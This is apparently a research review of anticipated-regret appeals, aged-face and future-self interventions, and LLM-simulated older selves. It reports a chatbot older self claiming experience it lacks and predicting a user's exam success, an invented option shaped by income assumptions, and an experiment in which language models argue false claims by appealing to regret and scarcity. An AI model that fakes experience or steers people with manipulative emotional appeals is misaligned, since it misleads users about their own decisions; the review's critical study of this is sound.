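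Some researchers think regret questions fail because they provoke *reactance*, the urge to resist when someone seems to be taking away one's freedom to choose. A person who feels pushed towards screening might become less willing to go, simply to show that the decision is still theirs.

In their plan for INORDAR, O'Carroll and colleagues describe a trial with 4,391 new blood donors. Answering a questionnaire led to more donations, but adding regret questions didn't increase them further. The regret questions stood on their own, and the researchers wondered whether donors had seen them as a clumsy emotional appeal. Brewer and colleagues had a similar worry after early work on a vaccination campaign, so they quoted a local parent who said she would feel awful if her children got sick because she hadn't had them vaccinated.

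Hunkin, Turnbull and Zajac (2020) tested reactance directly in *Considering anticipated regret may reduce colorectal cancer screening intentions*. They analysed online survey answers from 666 Australians aged 45 and over who had first read a message about bowel screening. Half answered regret questions before stating their intention to take part, and half answered them afterwards. Those who answered the regret questions first had intentions 0.18 of a standard deviation weaker. The difference was statistically clear only among people who scored well above average on a questionnaire about resisting pressure, which is roughly three in ten if the scores follow a bell curve.

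This is the best evidence for reactance, but it has several weaknesses. Of the people who answered the regret questions last, 61 per cent gave the highest possible rating for intention, so the regret questions had much more room to lower intentions than to raise them. The study also measured what people said they would do, not whether they did it. The study's trial registry entry, ANZCTR's *Considering anticipated regret may reduce colorectal cancer screening intentions* (2018), dates from about a year after the survey closed, so it can't confirm that the team had planned the reactance test in advance.

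The people who answered the regret questions first also expected less regret. The questions may have made some of them realise that they wouldn't mind very much, rather than provoking resistance. A reminder of future regret is unlikely to motivate someone who doesn't expect to feel any. In INORDAR, the average answer to the regret questions was almost exactly the midpoint of the scale.

Hunkin and colleagues also tested a version of O'Carroll and colleagues' explanation for the low registration rate in INORDAR. Some people rated their disgust at handling stool samples before stating their intentions, and others rated it afterwards. The order made no clear difference to their intentions. Disgust at a stool sample may not work the same way as fear about organ donation, but the result makes it less certain that unpleasant questions explain the low registration rate.

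The Scottish trials offer only weak support for reactance. In both postal trials, people were slightly less likely to return the questionnaire if it contained regret questions. In ARTICS, those who returned the regret version also reported slightly weaker intentions, by 0.06 points on a seven-point scale. Reactance would predict these small signs of irritation, but the regret group sent back just as many kits as the others, so any irritation had little effect on what people did overall. Reactance may explain why a minority respond badly. In ARTICS, a simpler explanation for the lack of benefit is that most people probably ignored the questionnaire and most of those who answered it had already decided to take part.

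### How large is the effect on behaviour?

Three trials used official records to compare people who received a questionnaire with regret questions and people who received the same questionnaire without them. The ranges in the last column are approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the group sizes.

| Trial | Behaviour | Without regret questions | With regret questions | Difference in percentage points |
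|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical screening | Attended | 26% | 26% | 0 (−3 to +3) |
| ARTICS | Returned a kit | 56.9% | 57.4% | +0.5 (−0.5 to +1.5) |
| INORDAR | Registered as a donor | 5.4% | 4.5% | −0.9 (−2.1 to +0.4) |

Simpler messages have done better. In an earlier trial that O'Carroll and colleagues describe, 59.0 per cent of people returned a bowel screening kit when an ordinary letter had told them to expect it, compared with 53.9 per cent when it arrived without warning.

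These trials tested questions that people could ignore or answer "no". They did not test a confident prediction of regret from someone the listener trusts, or a simulated older self who says it still feels that regret. They also dealt with health actions that people had already been officially encouraged to take, and asked only about the regret of not acting.

The best estimate is that regret questions sent by post have almost no effect on behaviour. Among people who answered them in ARTICS, the difference was about one extra kit per hundred. Even if the true overall effect were at the top of the range in the table and came entirely from the third of people who replied, it would be only four or five extra kits per hundred of them.

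## Do pictures of and letters to an older self change behaviour?

Researchers show people photographs of themselves made to look older, or have them write letters to an older self, to make them care more about the person they will become. Questions about regret instead require people to predict how that person will feel.

### Treating the future self as a stranger

The theory behind these methods is that people neglect an older self who feels like a stranger, as Parfit's young smoker did. *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues, 2011) quotes Parfit's comparison of future selves with future generations, who have no vote on what people do to them today. It also cites brain scans in which thinking about one's future self produced activity similar to that produced by thinking about a stranger. The people whose brain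 activity differed most between thinking about their present and future selves were also the most impatient about money, though this is only a correlation.

People make sacrifices for friends and family, and they give more readily to charity when they learn about a particular person in need. *Saving for retirement* (Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues, 2023) uses both facts to explain why a vivid picture of the older self might help.

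The theory predicts that people who feel closer to their future self will give more weight to later consequences. For pensions, this clearly means saving more, because almost any older self would like more money. But the 24-year-old deciding between a job and graduate school could feel very close to her 54-year-old self and still not know which choice that woman would prefer. Someone who wanted her to apply to graduate school would have to supply that preference.

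The best-known measure of future self-continuity is a set of seven pairs of circles with increasing overlap. People choose the pair that shows how similar they feel to themselves in ten years. Other researchers measure vividness separately. In *Friends with My Future Self*, Van Gelder, Luciano and colleagues (2015) asked teenagers whether they had a clear image of themselves in 15 years. They also showed the teenagers five pictures of one face, each blurrier than the last, and asked which was as clear as their image of their older self.

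These measures have two weaknesses. Someone who has just looked at a picture of herself as an old woman can probably guess that the researchers want a high score. The circles may also combine feelings that have different effects. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* reports that people followed through on their plans better when they felt connected to their future self but not similar to it. This makes sense for someone who wants to change, but a single closeness score would not separate connection from similarity.

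### An aged face and an imaginary pension

Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues ran four experiments with aged faces. In two, participants put on a virtual-reality headset and looked into a virtual mirror. In the other two, they moved a slider on an ordinary screen to choose how much of their salary to save, from 0 to 10 per cent, while a picture of their own face appeared beside the slider.

| Participants | What the comparison group saw | Outcome | Own aged face | Comparison group |
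|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 young adults | Own current face in the mirror | Share of an imaginary $1,000 put into a retirement fund | $172 | $80 |
| 21 young adults | Someone else's aged face in the mirror | Patience on three money tasks, in standard deviations from the average | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 42 students | Own current face, with changing expressions | Salary saved | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| 40 US adults aged 18 to 35 | Own current face, with a neutral expression | Salary saved | 6.2% | 4.4% |

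If the aged faces had no effect, chance would produce differences this large about 2 to 7 times in 100, depending on the experiment. Four results in the same direction are more convincing than one. But the groups had only about 10 to 25 people each. In groups that small, only a large difference can be distinguished from chance, so the true effects are probably smaller than the reported ones. The researchers also left out two students with extreme answers, both from the group that saw aged faces.

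Almost all the choices were hypothetical. The exception was one of the three money tasks given to the 21 young adults, who chose repeatedly between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The researchers picked one of each person's choices at random and paid a third of the sum chosen.

The experiment with these 21 people was also the best at separating possible explanations. Both groups saw an aged face, so both had reason to think about old age. The researchers also hid the purpose of the money tasks, which made it harder for participants to guess what they wanted. They pretended that the session had finished early and offered participants a choice of three surveys by "other researchers" to fill the time, all of which led to the same questions. But the evidence that people need to see their *own* aged face comes from only about ten people in each group, and the difference narrowly missed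 the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The experiment with changing expressions resembled a wordless regret appeal. Students' older faces looked happier as they raised their savings and sadder as they lowered them. In the comparison group, the current face looked sadder as savings rose. Students may have moved the slider just to see a smile, so the researchers repeated the experiment with neutral faces. The difference between the groups was about 1.8 percentage points with neutral faces and 1.6 with changing ones. The samples were small and made up of different people, but there was no sign that an unhappy older self persuades better than a neutral one.

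In the neutral-face experiment, people who saw their aged face also felt closer to their future self, scoring 4.4 out of 7 on the circles compared with 3.3. People who felt closer chose to save more, and Hershfield and colleagues concluded that closeness explained the effect. But they randomly assigned only the faces, so the link between closeness and saving is a correlation, like the one between motivation and flu shots.

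### Letters, cheating and delinquency

Writing a letter is a simpler way to bring the older self to mind. In *Vividness of the future self predicts delinquency* (2013), young adults wrote to themselves either 20 years or three months in the future. They then read about dilemmas such as whether to buy a stolen computer. Those who had written to the more distant self were less inclined to break the law.

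The Association for Psychological Science's *Is juvenile delinquency a failure of imagination?* explains the choice of comparison group. An arrest usually follows a crime fairly quickly, so imagining the next three months should also make people think about consequences. The comparison therefore controls for the effects of writing a letter and thinking about the near future. But looking 20 years ahead might also remind people of a career or children that a criminal record would put at risk, so the comparison doesn't show that they felt closer to their older selves.

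The result may not be reliable. *Letters to our Future Selves?* reports direct replications of this experiment and of a similar one on risky investments, and the results cast doubt on both original findings. The replications are better evidence than the original experiments because the researchers recorded their plans in advance and used samples large enough to detect the effects.

Rutchick, Slepian and colleagues (2018), in *Future Self-Continuity Is Associated With Improved Health and Increases Exercise Behavior*, used the same two kinds of letter and found that people who came to feel more continuity with their distant self exercised more over the next few days. This measure is closer to real life than a decision about an imaginary stolen computer, but it covers only a short period.

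The 2013 paper also reports an experiment on actual cheating. Participants saw either their current face or an aged one in a virtual mirror, then took a trivia quiz for cash. The quiz was so hard that an honest high score was almost impossible, but the last page listed the answers and participants marked their own work. Those who had seen their older face were less likely to claim a high score. The quiz had no obvious link to ageing, so participants probably did not guess what the researchers expected. However, nobody in the comparison group saw an aged face, so a picture of an elderly stranger might have worked just as well.

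Van Gelder, Luciano and colleagues tested the idea on Facebook, where Dutch pupils aged 16 to 19 "befriended" an avatar of themselves, either at their current age or 15 years older. The avatar sent them one scripted message a day for a week. The older avatar asked about their future, such as what they would be doing in three years, and the current-age avatar asked about the present. Before and after the week of messages, pupils reported how often in the past week they had done things such as skipping school, drinking or damaging property.

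On a scale where 1 means "never" and 2 means "once or twice", the average fell from 1.27 to 1.23 among pupils with an older avatar and rose from 1.36 to 1.40 among the others. Chance would produce a difference this large about 6 times in 100, or 14 times in 100 with the ten questions the researchers had planned to use. They dropped a question about cheating in exams because they did not know whether both schools had held any.

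A bigger problem is that all the pupils with older avatars went to one school and all the others went to another. The researchers did this to keep the groups from discussing the study with each other, but any other difference between the schools could therefore explain the result. About two-fifths of the gap between the groups came from the question about skipping school. Truancy rose at the comparison school, while nobody who completed the study at the older-avatar school reported any in either week. A change in one school's timetable could have caused that. Dropout also differed, as 37 of 69 pupils finished the study in the older-avatar group and 50 of 64 did in the other.

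*Interaction with the future self in virtual reality reduces self-defeating behavior* (van Gelder, Cornet and colleagues, 2022), a study of 24 convicted offenders, had even less to compare its results against. In virtual reality, the men switched between their present body and one ten years older. As their older selves, they judged their current habits and recorded advice, which they then heard as their present selves. A week later, their average score for self-defeating behaviour, such as drinking and overspending, had fallen from 3.3 to 2.8, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

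Because everyone had the virtual-reality session, the researchers later measured 23 other offenders who had not, and found little change. But these men started with a score of only 2.3. High scores tend to fall back towards the average even without an intervention, so the two groups are hard to compare.

A week after the session, the offenders who met their older selves also felt they had fewer opportunities in life than they had reported just after it. Van Gelder and colleagues suggest that facing the results of past choices may be necessary for positive change. But it could also just be discouraging. The study had no randomly assigned comparison group, so it can't show which explanation is right.

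### Imagining a particular event

People can think about their future without picturing an older self at all. In *episodic future thinking*, they imagine a specific event in their own future, such as a friend's wedding in two months. Researchers often test whether this makes them more willing to wait for money. A common formula for such choices is

V = A / (1 + rD)

Here *A* is a sum someone will receive after *D* days, *V* is what it is worth to her today, and *r* is how impatient she is. If her *r* is 0.02, a payment of $60 in 50 days is worth 60 / (1 + 1) = $30 to her now, so she would rather have $35 today. If imagining the wedding halves her *r* to 0.01, the same payment is worth 60 / 1.5 = $40, so she would rather wait for the $60.

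*It will be worth it, in the end*, a review of research on everyday choices between now and later, describes a meta-analysis which found that episodic future thinking improved health choices, such as how much to eat, about as much as financial ones. It also describes a study in which people who did the exercise consumed fewer calories in a food court.

These results suggest that a picture of one's face may not be necessary. A fair test of an aged photograph would therefore compare it with an exercise in which people think just as hard about their future but see no face. Most of the experiments above compared it with a current photograph, so they can't separate the effect of seeing the older self from the effect of thinking about the future.

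### The savings trial in Mexico

Shah points out in *Trying to save for retirement?* that most early research on saving involved hypothetical choices, often by Western undergraduates. Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues ran a much larger test with real money in August 2018. They worked with a Mexican pension fund whose customers could pay in extra savings through the government pension regulator's mobile app. They randomly divided all 48,853 of the fund's customers who used the app into two groups and sent each customer eight messages over the month.

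One group received ordinary reminders to save. The other received invitations to meet their future self, with lines such as "Your future self has a message for you." Customers who followed the link could take a selfie and see themselves about 20 years older. The picture appeared above a question about how much they wanted to save so that this person could live well.

In the group invited to meet their future self, 45 per cent visited the page, 28 per cent took a selfie and 10.5 per cent clicked through to the savings app, but far fewer changed how much they saved. The ranges in the last column are approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the published figures.

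| Outcome in August 2018 | Ordinary reminders | Future-self invitations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made any voluntary contribution | 14.9% | 14.8% | −0.1 points (−0.7 to +0.5) |
| Made recurring contributions | 13.7% | 13.3% | −0.4 points (−1.0 to +0.2) |
| Made a one-time contribution | 1.5% | 1.7% | +0.2 points (0.0 to +0.5) |
| One-time contributions per customer | 45 pesos | 69 pesos | +24 pesos (−11 to +60) |

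In one group, 412 people made a one-time contribution, compared with 355 in the other, an increase of 57. Even if all 57 extra contributors had seen their aged face, that would be about 8 for every 1,000 people who took a selfie.

Before the trial, the researchers registered two yes-or-no outcomes: whether customers signed up for recurring deposits and whether they made any voluntary contribution. Neither showed an effect. The researchers later added one-time contributions as an outcome, saying they had overlooked a measure of practical interest. That may be reasonable, but testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will differ by chance, and Robalino and colleagues advise caution for this reason.

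They also report that one-time contributors gave 43 per cent more on average in the future-self group. This comparison leaves out customers who made no one-time contribution, and the invitations may have changed who contributed. With about 400 contributors in each group, a few large deposits could also shift the average. The fair comparison covers all customers. On that measure, the difference was 24 pesos per customer, a little over one US dollar, and could be due to chance.

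The claim that the invitations could raise almost 500 pesos for every peso spent depends on the same 24 pesos. Robalino and colleagues multiplied that figure by the app's 2.2 million users and divided the total by the estimated cost of sending invitations to all of them. If the true difference were zero, the return would be zero. Still, the messages are so cheap that even a very small effect could justify the cost.

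The trial doesn't show whether any extra saving lasted, because the researchers counted only contributions made in the month they sent the messages. Someone who deposited money in August might have saved less in September.

The trial also doesn't show why people saved. Both groups received the same number of messages, so a simple reminder can't explain the difference. But only one group was given a new filter to try and a personal question to answer, and Robalino and colleagues acknowledge that this may just have made people pay more attention to saving. A third group could have tested this by trying a filter unrelated to age before answering a similar question. However, the trial may have understated the effect of aged faces, because the ordinary reminders led straight to the savings app, while the future-self invitations took people through an outside website first, and some may have given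 up there.

### Feeling closer without acting differently

If closeness to the future self drives behaviour, increasing it should change what people do. *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self* reports the most direct test. Researchers in the Netherlands asked 321 first-year university students to set personal goals and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group used an app for three weeks to interact with an avatar of themselves ten years older. The second had three virtual-reality sessions in which they took turns being their present and older selves. The third only set goals.

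Students given either version pictured their older selves more vividly, felt more connected to them and felt better about their future than students who only set goals, by between 0.35 and 0.49 of a standard deviation. Six months later, they still felt better about their future, but most of the gain in vividness and connection had disappeared.

The students' behaviour hardly changed. Neither the virtual-reality version nor the app reduced self-defeating behaviour such as missing classes, and university records showed no effect on grades. The virtual-reality group reported more progress on their weekly goals, but a researcher met them each week and helped them set those goals. The app group had no such help and made no more progress than students who only set goals. Neither group did better on monthly goals.

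This trial was much larger than most of the earlier experiments, assigned students at random and followed them for six months. It suggests that making people feel closer to their older self for a few weeks is not enough to change their habits. The exercise might do more for other people, since first-year students may already think about their future a lot.

An aged photograph may even make people feel less close to their future self. Yeung and Chung (2025), in *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, showed 203 workers in Hong Kong either an aged or a current photograph of themselves. Those who saw the aged one had more negative feelings about their future self, and these feelings were associated with less closeness to it. A wrinkled face doesn't show whether someone will be happy, well off or loved. A chatbot that speaks as the older self can add those details, favourable or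 not.

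## What happens when a language model speaks as someone's older self?

A language model that plays a user's older self can invent a career, a family and views on the decision the user faces, and answer questions about them. Since 2024, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and elsewhere have tried this with several hundred people, most of them under 30.

### Building the older self

The method in *Future You* begins with a questionnaire. The user describes her present life, including the people who matter most to her, a turning point, a low point and something she is proud of. Then she describes the work, finances, family, home and typical day she would like to have at 60. She also uploads a photograph of herself, and image-editing software adds wrinkles and white hair in a few seconds.

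The software puts the user's answers into a template that describes the character the language model will play. This character is 60, has succeeded in the career the user named, lives where and how the user hoped to, and can "give definitive advice". The model then writes a set of "future memories". For a user who hopes to teach biology at a Boston high school, it might write about helping a struggling student pass the class. The software combines these memories into one backstory, which helps keep the older self's answers consistent.

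The user talks to this character in what looks like an ordinary messaging app, with the aged photograph as its profile picture. The model writes first, following a script. It introduces itself, mentions that the user's future may turn out differently, and describes what became of the dream it had "when I was your age". It also tells its happiest family stories without being asked. After that, the user can ask whatever she likes.

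MIT News points out that different answers to the questionnaire produce a totally different conversation. If the 24-year-old filled it in after a bad week at work, her simulated 60-year-old self might differ from the one she would have talked to a month earlier.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues' system adds a moving face and a cloned voice. The portrait plays a "listening" video while the user talks and a "talking" video when it replies. The background matches the decision, so an older self who chose medicine appears in a lab coat at a clinic. If the user is silent for 20 seconds, the avatar says that big decisions can feel overwhelming and that it is there to talk.

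This system also writes separate memories for each option the user is considering. The memories cover achievements (such as publishing papers and earning tenure), everyday feelings (such as contentment over a morning coffee), and a sense of purpose. The 24-year-old could talk to two versions of herself at 54, one who went to graduate school and one who took the job.

### Does talking to an older self make people feel closer to it?

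*Future You* reports a preregistered experiment with 344 people aged 18 to 30. One group filled in the questionnaire about their lives and chatted with their older self for 10 to 30 minutes. A second group only filled in the questionnaire, a third chatted with a generic assistant, and a fourth did neither. Everyone rated their feelings before and after on seven-point scales.

| Group | People | Change in future self-continuity | Change in anxiety |
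|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and older self | 73 | +0.42 | −0.68 |
| Questionnaire only | 76 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Generic chatbot | 103 | +0.06 | −0.12 |
| Neither | 92 | 0.00 | +0.21 |

Talking to the older self increased future self-continuity by about 0.8 of a standard deviation and reduced anxiety by about 0.7, compared with neither talking to it nor filling in the questionnaire. But people who only filled in the questionnaire showed about half of the same gain in continuity, so much of the gain may have come from writing about life at 60.

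The remaining 0.20 points are the best estimate of what the conversation added. According to the paper, chance would produce a gap this large about 4 times in 100. A simple test on the published averages and spreads gives about 7 in 100, so the evidence is borderline. The conversation had a clearer effect on how similar people felt to their older self, which is one part of the measure. That part rose by 0.58 points with the conversation and 0.13 without it.

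The generic chatbot also made people feel better. It reduced feelings of being unmotivated by 0.58 points, compared with 0.77 for the older self. The older self had a larger advantage in reducing anxiety, but even that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the relief may have come from a pleasant chat.

People who talked to their older self did not become more optimistic, nor did they think more about the future consequences of their actions (the average change was −0.01). They should think more about those consequences if feeling closer to an older self makes people act in its interests. Similarly, first-year students in the Dutch trial felt closer to their older selves but hardly changed their behaviour.

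It is also somewhat unclear who was in the analysis. The researchers recruited 400 people and removed 56 for failing attention checks or having technical problems, which leaves 344, but the published test for anxiety implies a sample of 380. The two groups with the long questionnaire together ended up with 149 people, and the other two with 195. If the groups started out equal, the questionnaire groups lost more people, and those who remained may have been unusually willing to think about their future.

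### Text, voice or a moving face

A cloned voice and an animated face might make an older self more convincing than text. A later *Future You* paper, by Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, tested this with 92 adults aged 18 to 40, split into four groups of 23. Three groups talked for about seven to ten minutes with an older self, which used text in one group, a cloned voice in another, and a cloned voice with a moving portrait in the third. The control group talked with a chatbot that had a neutral synthetic voice and a neutral face.

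All three versions increased future self-continuity more than the control did. After adjusting for people's starting scores, the advantage was 0.76 points for voice, 0.74 for the moving portrait and 0.60 for text. The portrait had the largest effect on how vividly people pictured their older self, at 1.08 points compared with about 0.9 for the others. None of the differences between formats was statistically clear, but with 23 people per group, the study had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.8 of a standard deviation or more, so it may have missed a smaller benefit from adding a face.

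When Albrecht and colleagues compared the groups with each other, they found no clear differences in emotions, motivation or hope, although some of these scores rose within particular groups. These results don't support the abstract's claim that well-being and motivation also improved compared with the control group. The two studies also differ in which part of future self-continuity changed. In the first, the conversation mainly made people feel more similar to their older self, while in the second it made the older self more vivid and had no clear effect on similarity.

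Participants did not rate their older self as clearly more persuasive or trustworthy than the generic voice. This is surprising if people treat an older self as someone who knows them and wants the best for them. A larger study might find a difference, but this one gives no good evidence that a familiar face and voice make a chatbot's advice more convincing.

The paper also concludes that the quality of the language model matters more than the format, but the test behind this claim had no human participants. Four models each held conversations with five simulated users based on real people's profiles, and another language model, GPT-4, scored the results. Claude 4 averaged 6.15 and GPT-3.5 averaged 4.37. Better models may well be more effective, but these scores don't show how real users would have felt.

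Format may also affect what people talk about. Career and business made up 53 per cent of messages in the text version. Reflections on happiness, the meaning of life and the future made up 19 per cent of messages in text, 26 per cent with voice and 31 per cent with the portrait. Family came up about equally often in all three. The 24-year-old might therefore discuss her career prospects if she typed and what would make her happy if she spoke. However, the researchers used software to group the messages into themes, and each format had only 23 users.

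### Letters from three years ahead

In *Letters from Future Self*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 36 students and recent graduates in South Korea who were exploring careers. Everyone wrote a letter to themselves three years in the future. Twelve then wrote the reply themselves, twelve received a reply written by the language model GPT-4o, and twelve chatted with a model playing their future self.

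People who received a letter rated their immersion in the future it described at 6.5 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for people who wrote their own reply and 4.5 for people who chatted. In interviews, letter readers often said the letter sounded like them, and one found the imitation "somewhat scary". People who chatted were more likely to compare the chatbot to a friend or a career counsellor. Answering follow-up questions may make a chatbot feel more like an adviser than an older self.

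Jeon and colleagues found that the three methods had similar effects on how people felt about their futures, but with twelve people per group, they could have missed anything except a large difference. Across all the groups, future self-continuity rose from 5.2 to 5.7 immediately after the exercise and fell back to 5.3 a week later, when career goals were still clearer and stress about careers was still lower. Every group did some version of the exercise, so the study can't show how much people would have changed without it.

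Jeon and colleagues worry that people will treat an older self as a fortune teller, and the interviews and transcripts give some reason for that worry. One participant asked how long it would take to pass an exam, and the model predicted success within two years. Asked whether to do an internship or the exam first, it recommended the exam, adding "From my experience", although it had no such experience. Another participant wished the older self would just say "Do this" or "Don't do that". A participant who read a letter resolved to pass an exam that year to achieve the life it described.

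### Can an older self change a decision?

Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the 24-year-old's situation. They recruited 192 people in the United States who each had an important decision to make in the coming year. Education accounted for 37 per cent of the decisions, careers for 26 per cent and moving for 17 per cent. Participants wrote down two options, A and B, and said which they were leaning towards.

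The researchers then randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group met an older self who had chosen A, another met one who had chosen B, and a third met both. A fourth group met both and also an older self who had chosen option C, which the system had invented. For someone torn between medicine and engineering, C might be a professorship in bioengineering. The control group thought about the decision in their usual way and clicked a button when they were ready. Afterwards, everyone chose again.

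The researchers compared the groups with Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability (the *p*-value) that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when *p* is below 0.05. A one-sided test counts only differences in the predicted direction, while a two-sided test counts differences in either direction. The last two columns below are new calculations based on the counts implied by the paper's percentages.

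| Outcome | Met older selves | Control | Published *p* | Recalculated, one-sided | Recalculated, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met A only: moved to A | 7 of 38 (18.4%) | 3 of 37 (8.1%) | 0.068 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Met B only: moved to B | 6 of 39 (15.4%) | 2 of 37 (given as 5.3%) | 0.054 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Met A and B: moved to either | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 4 of 37 (10.8%) | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
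| Met A, B and C: chose C or another new option | 8 of 40 (20.0%) | 1 of 37 (2.7%) | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.030 |

According to the abstract, meeting a single older self "significantly increased" moves towards its option, but the published *p*-values are above 0.05 and are described in the results section as only marginally significant. The recalculated *p*-values are much higher. The published values for the other two comparisons match one-sided tests, but those for the single older selves match neither one-sided nor two-sided tests.

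The paper also gives two different figures for the share of controls who moved to B, 5.3 per cent and 2.7 per cent. Only the second, which is 1 person in 37, fits the total of 4 controls who moved. With that figure, the one-sided p-value for B falls to 0.06 and the two-sided p-value to 0.11, so the result still isn't significant.

The evidence is better for the groups that met two or three older selves, since both p-values stay below 0.05 with a two-sided test. But the researchers made four comparisons, and neither p-value would pass a common correction that divides the threshold by four, to 0.0125. Unlike *Future You*, the paper does not mention registering its comparisons in advance.

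### How many people would a clear answer need?

The weak results for single older selves do not show that they have no effect. The groups were simply too small. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to detect a difference between two percentages:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of people who move in each group. The 1.96 sets the usual two-sided threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For 18.4 and 8.1 per cent, the calculation is

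n = 7.84 × (0.150 + 0.074) / 0.103² ≈ 166

A slightly more exact calculation gives 169, so the experiment needed about 170 people per group and had 37 or 38. Even if a single older self really does raise the share who move, from 8.1 to 18.4 per cent, a study this small would detect it only about one time in four. The experiment's results are compatible with anything from a drop of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 25.

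### Steering people or unsettling them

About as many people moved to an option after meeting both older selves as after meeting only the one who chose it. Seven of 38 people moved to A after meeting only the older self who chose A, and eight of 38 did so after meeting both. For B, the figures were six of 39 and five of 38. If an older self steered people towards its own choice, meeting a second one who chose differently should have weakened the effect. The numbers are small, but they fit another explanation, that talking about a decision makes people reconsider it and they then move in both directions.

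The tests for single older selves also count only moves towards the option that the older self had chosen, so they would miss anyone who met a contented older doctor and decided against medicine. The paper models who changed their mind, and the model's fit statistics imply that 59 of the 192 participants did. The moves in the table account for about 39 of them. If some of the other 20 moved away from their older self's choice, the net effect of meeting that self would be smaller than it appears in the table.

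The same model produced the claim that people with a stronger sense of agency, or control over their lives, were more likely to change their minds. UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self* calls this a key nuance. But the *p*-value was 0.062, and the model used 34 variables to explain 59 changes of mind, which is far too many variables for a reliable answer. There was stronger evidence that people who changed their minds reported weaker intentions to act on their new choice, so some of these changes might not have lasted.

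### The option nobody had thought of

One in five people who met three older selves chose the option that the system had invented. Conversations usually lasted 7 to 10 minutes in total, so participants may have spent only two or three minutes with the older self who had lived with that choice. Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* covers the version presented at the 2026 Augmented Humans conference and reports the same main result, 20 per cent compared with under 3 per cent.

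The comparison is limited because nobody suggested a specific new option to the control group. According to Science News, the researchers only asked them whether they would choose a path they had not considered before. A fairer control group would have read a sentence such as "Have you thought about becoming a bioengineering professor?" If one in five of them had also chosen it, the older self would have added nothing to the suggestion's effect.

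Simon van Baal, a decision scientist at the University of Leeds, told Science News that companies can draw people to worse options just because those options are new. An option invented by a language model might also reflect assumptions about the user. Science News describes preliminary research in which a chatbot advised people with higher incomes to dream big and people with lower incomes to take fewer risks. A system that asks about money before inventing an option could do the same, and might never show a 24-year-old who can't afford graduate school a future self who found a way to pay for it.

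### What the comparison groups leave out

Future self-continuity rose by 0.36 points in the control group and by 0.32 to 0.51 points in the groups that met older selves. The differences between groups were not statistically clear. If the older selves did change people's decisions, there is no sign that they did so by making people feel closer to their future. A new suggestion, a one-sided description or several minutes of concentrated attention could each explain a change of mind.

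To find out whether the older self matters, researchers would need to compare it with a stranger of 54 who describes the same career, achievements and contentment in an unfamiliar voice. None of these studies included that comparison. The control group in the study of text, voice and portraits heard a generic voice, but not the same life story. Van Baal would also have liked a group that talked with a real person, as people facing hard choices usually do.

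The experiment measured a choice on a survey about half an hour after participants had stated their first preference, and nobody followed up to see what they later decided. No study of an AI-generated older self has measured a real decision like whether the 24-year-old sends in her application.

### An older self with no regrets

All of these older selves had led good lives. Poonsiriwong and colleagues wanted users to see the best realistic version of each option. According to Science News, the team avoided negative futures because imagining them can increase distress. Jeon and colleagues told their model to combine a positive picture of the future with sympathy for the user's present struggles. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026), a framework for designing chatbots modelled on their users, also describes a future self for whom the user's current problem has worked out.

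An older self who chose medicine and describes only its rewards is making a case for medicine, even if it makes no suggestion. The paper on the decision experiment describes the single older selves as advocating for their option, although UCLA Anderson Review says the researchers designed the older selves not to make suggestions.

People writing as their own older selves can be less cheerful than the model. One participant in the letter study, writing from three years in the future, reported that things had not gone as smoothly as planned, that work could be boring and that most people don't end up doing what they love. When a participant who hoped to become a reporter asked, "are you happy?", the older self in GPT-4o's reply said yes, mentioned some tough moments and added that it did not regret its choices, although nobody had lived the life it described. The researchers selected both examples,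 so they don't show how often the model was more optimistic than people were.

A happy older self might still make someone anticipate regret. If the 24-year-old meets a woman of 54 who loved graduate school, she has a detailed picture of what she would give up by taking the job. Under regret theory, comparing the job with that life could affect her choice. If she met both older selves, she would know what she was giving up either way. This might help explain why people who met both often changed their minds, but the researchers did not measure anticipated regret.

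No published experiment appears to have had a simulated older self voice regret in order to change a decision. The closest evidence comes from the decision experiment, where participants could question their older selves freely. Some asked about regrets, but the paper does not analyse the answers. The memories behind those answers included lines such as "I remember wondering if I had made the right choice at your age", which express doubt within the story of a life that turned out well.

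Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, is developing a chatbot that would also show people how their options might go badly. She told Science News that hard choices are hard because neither option is better overall, so more information can't settle them. Her exercises take hours and ask people whether they can commit to one kind of life. They could leave the 24-year-old with two possible regrets, whereas a simulated 54-year-old self who still wishes she had applied would give her only one.

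## Do AI systems persuade better with regret and fear of missing out than with facts?

Researchers could measure the effect of an AI system's warning about regret by comparing conversations with and without the warning, but the closest they have come is an experiment in which language models tried to persuade other language models. Experiments with people have tested related appeals, such as guilt and fear of missing out, or have compared styles of political argument.

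### Models warning models about regret

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had four language models argue for false statements, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris (he worked in Munich). Each model wrote one message, then played the listener and completed the statement. The attempt succeeded if the listener gave the false answer. The researchers tested 1,919 statements, each without a suggested strategy and with eleven different strategies.

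The "affective forecasting" strategy is close to a regret appeal. The model was instructed to suggest that rejecting its view would bring regret, anxiety or exclusion, and that accepting it would bring pride, safety or approval. The scarcity strategy appealed to fear of missing out by presenting information as rare, exclusive or available only for a short time. Another strategy used sound reasoning backed by evidence, and a fourth used clear, rhythmic wording that is easy to remember.

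| Model | No strategy | Regret and other future feelings | Scarcity | Sound reasoning | Memorable wording |
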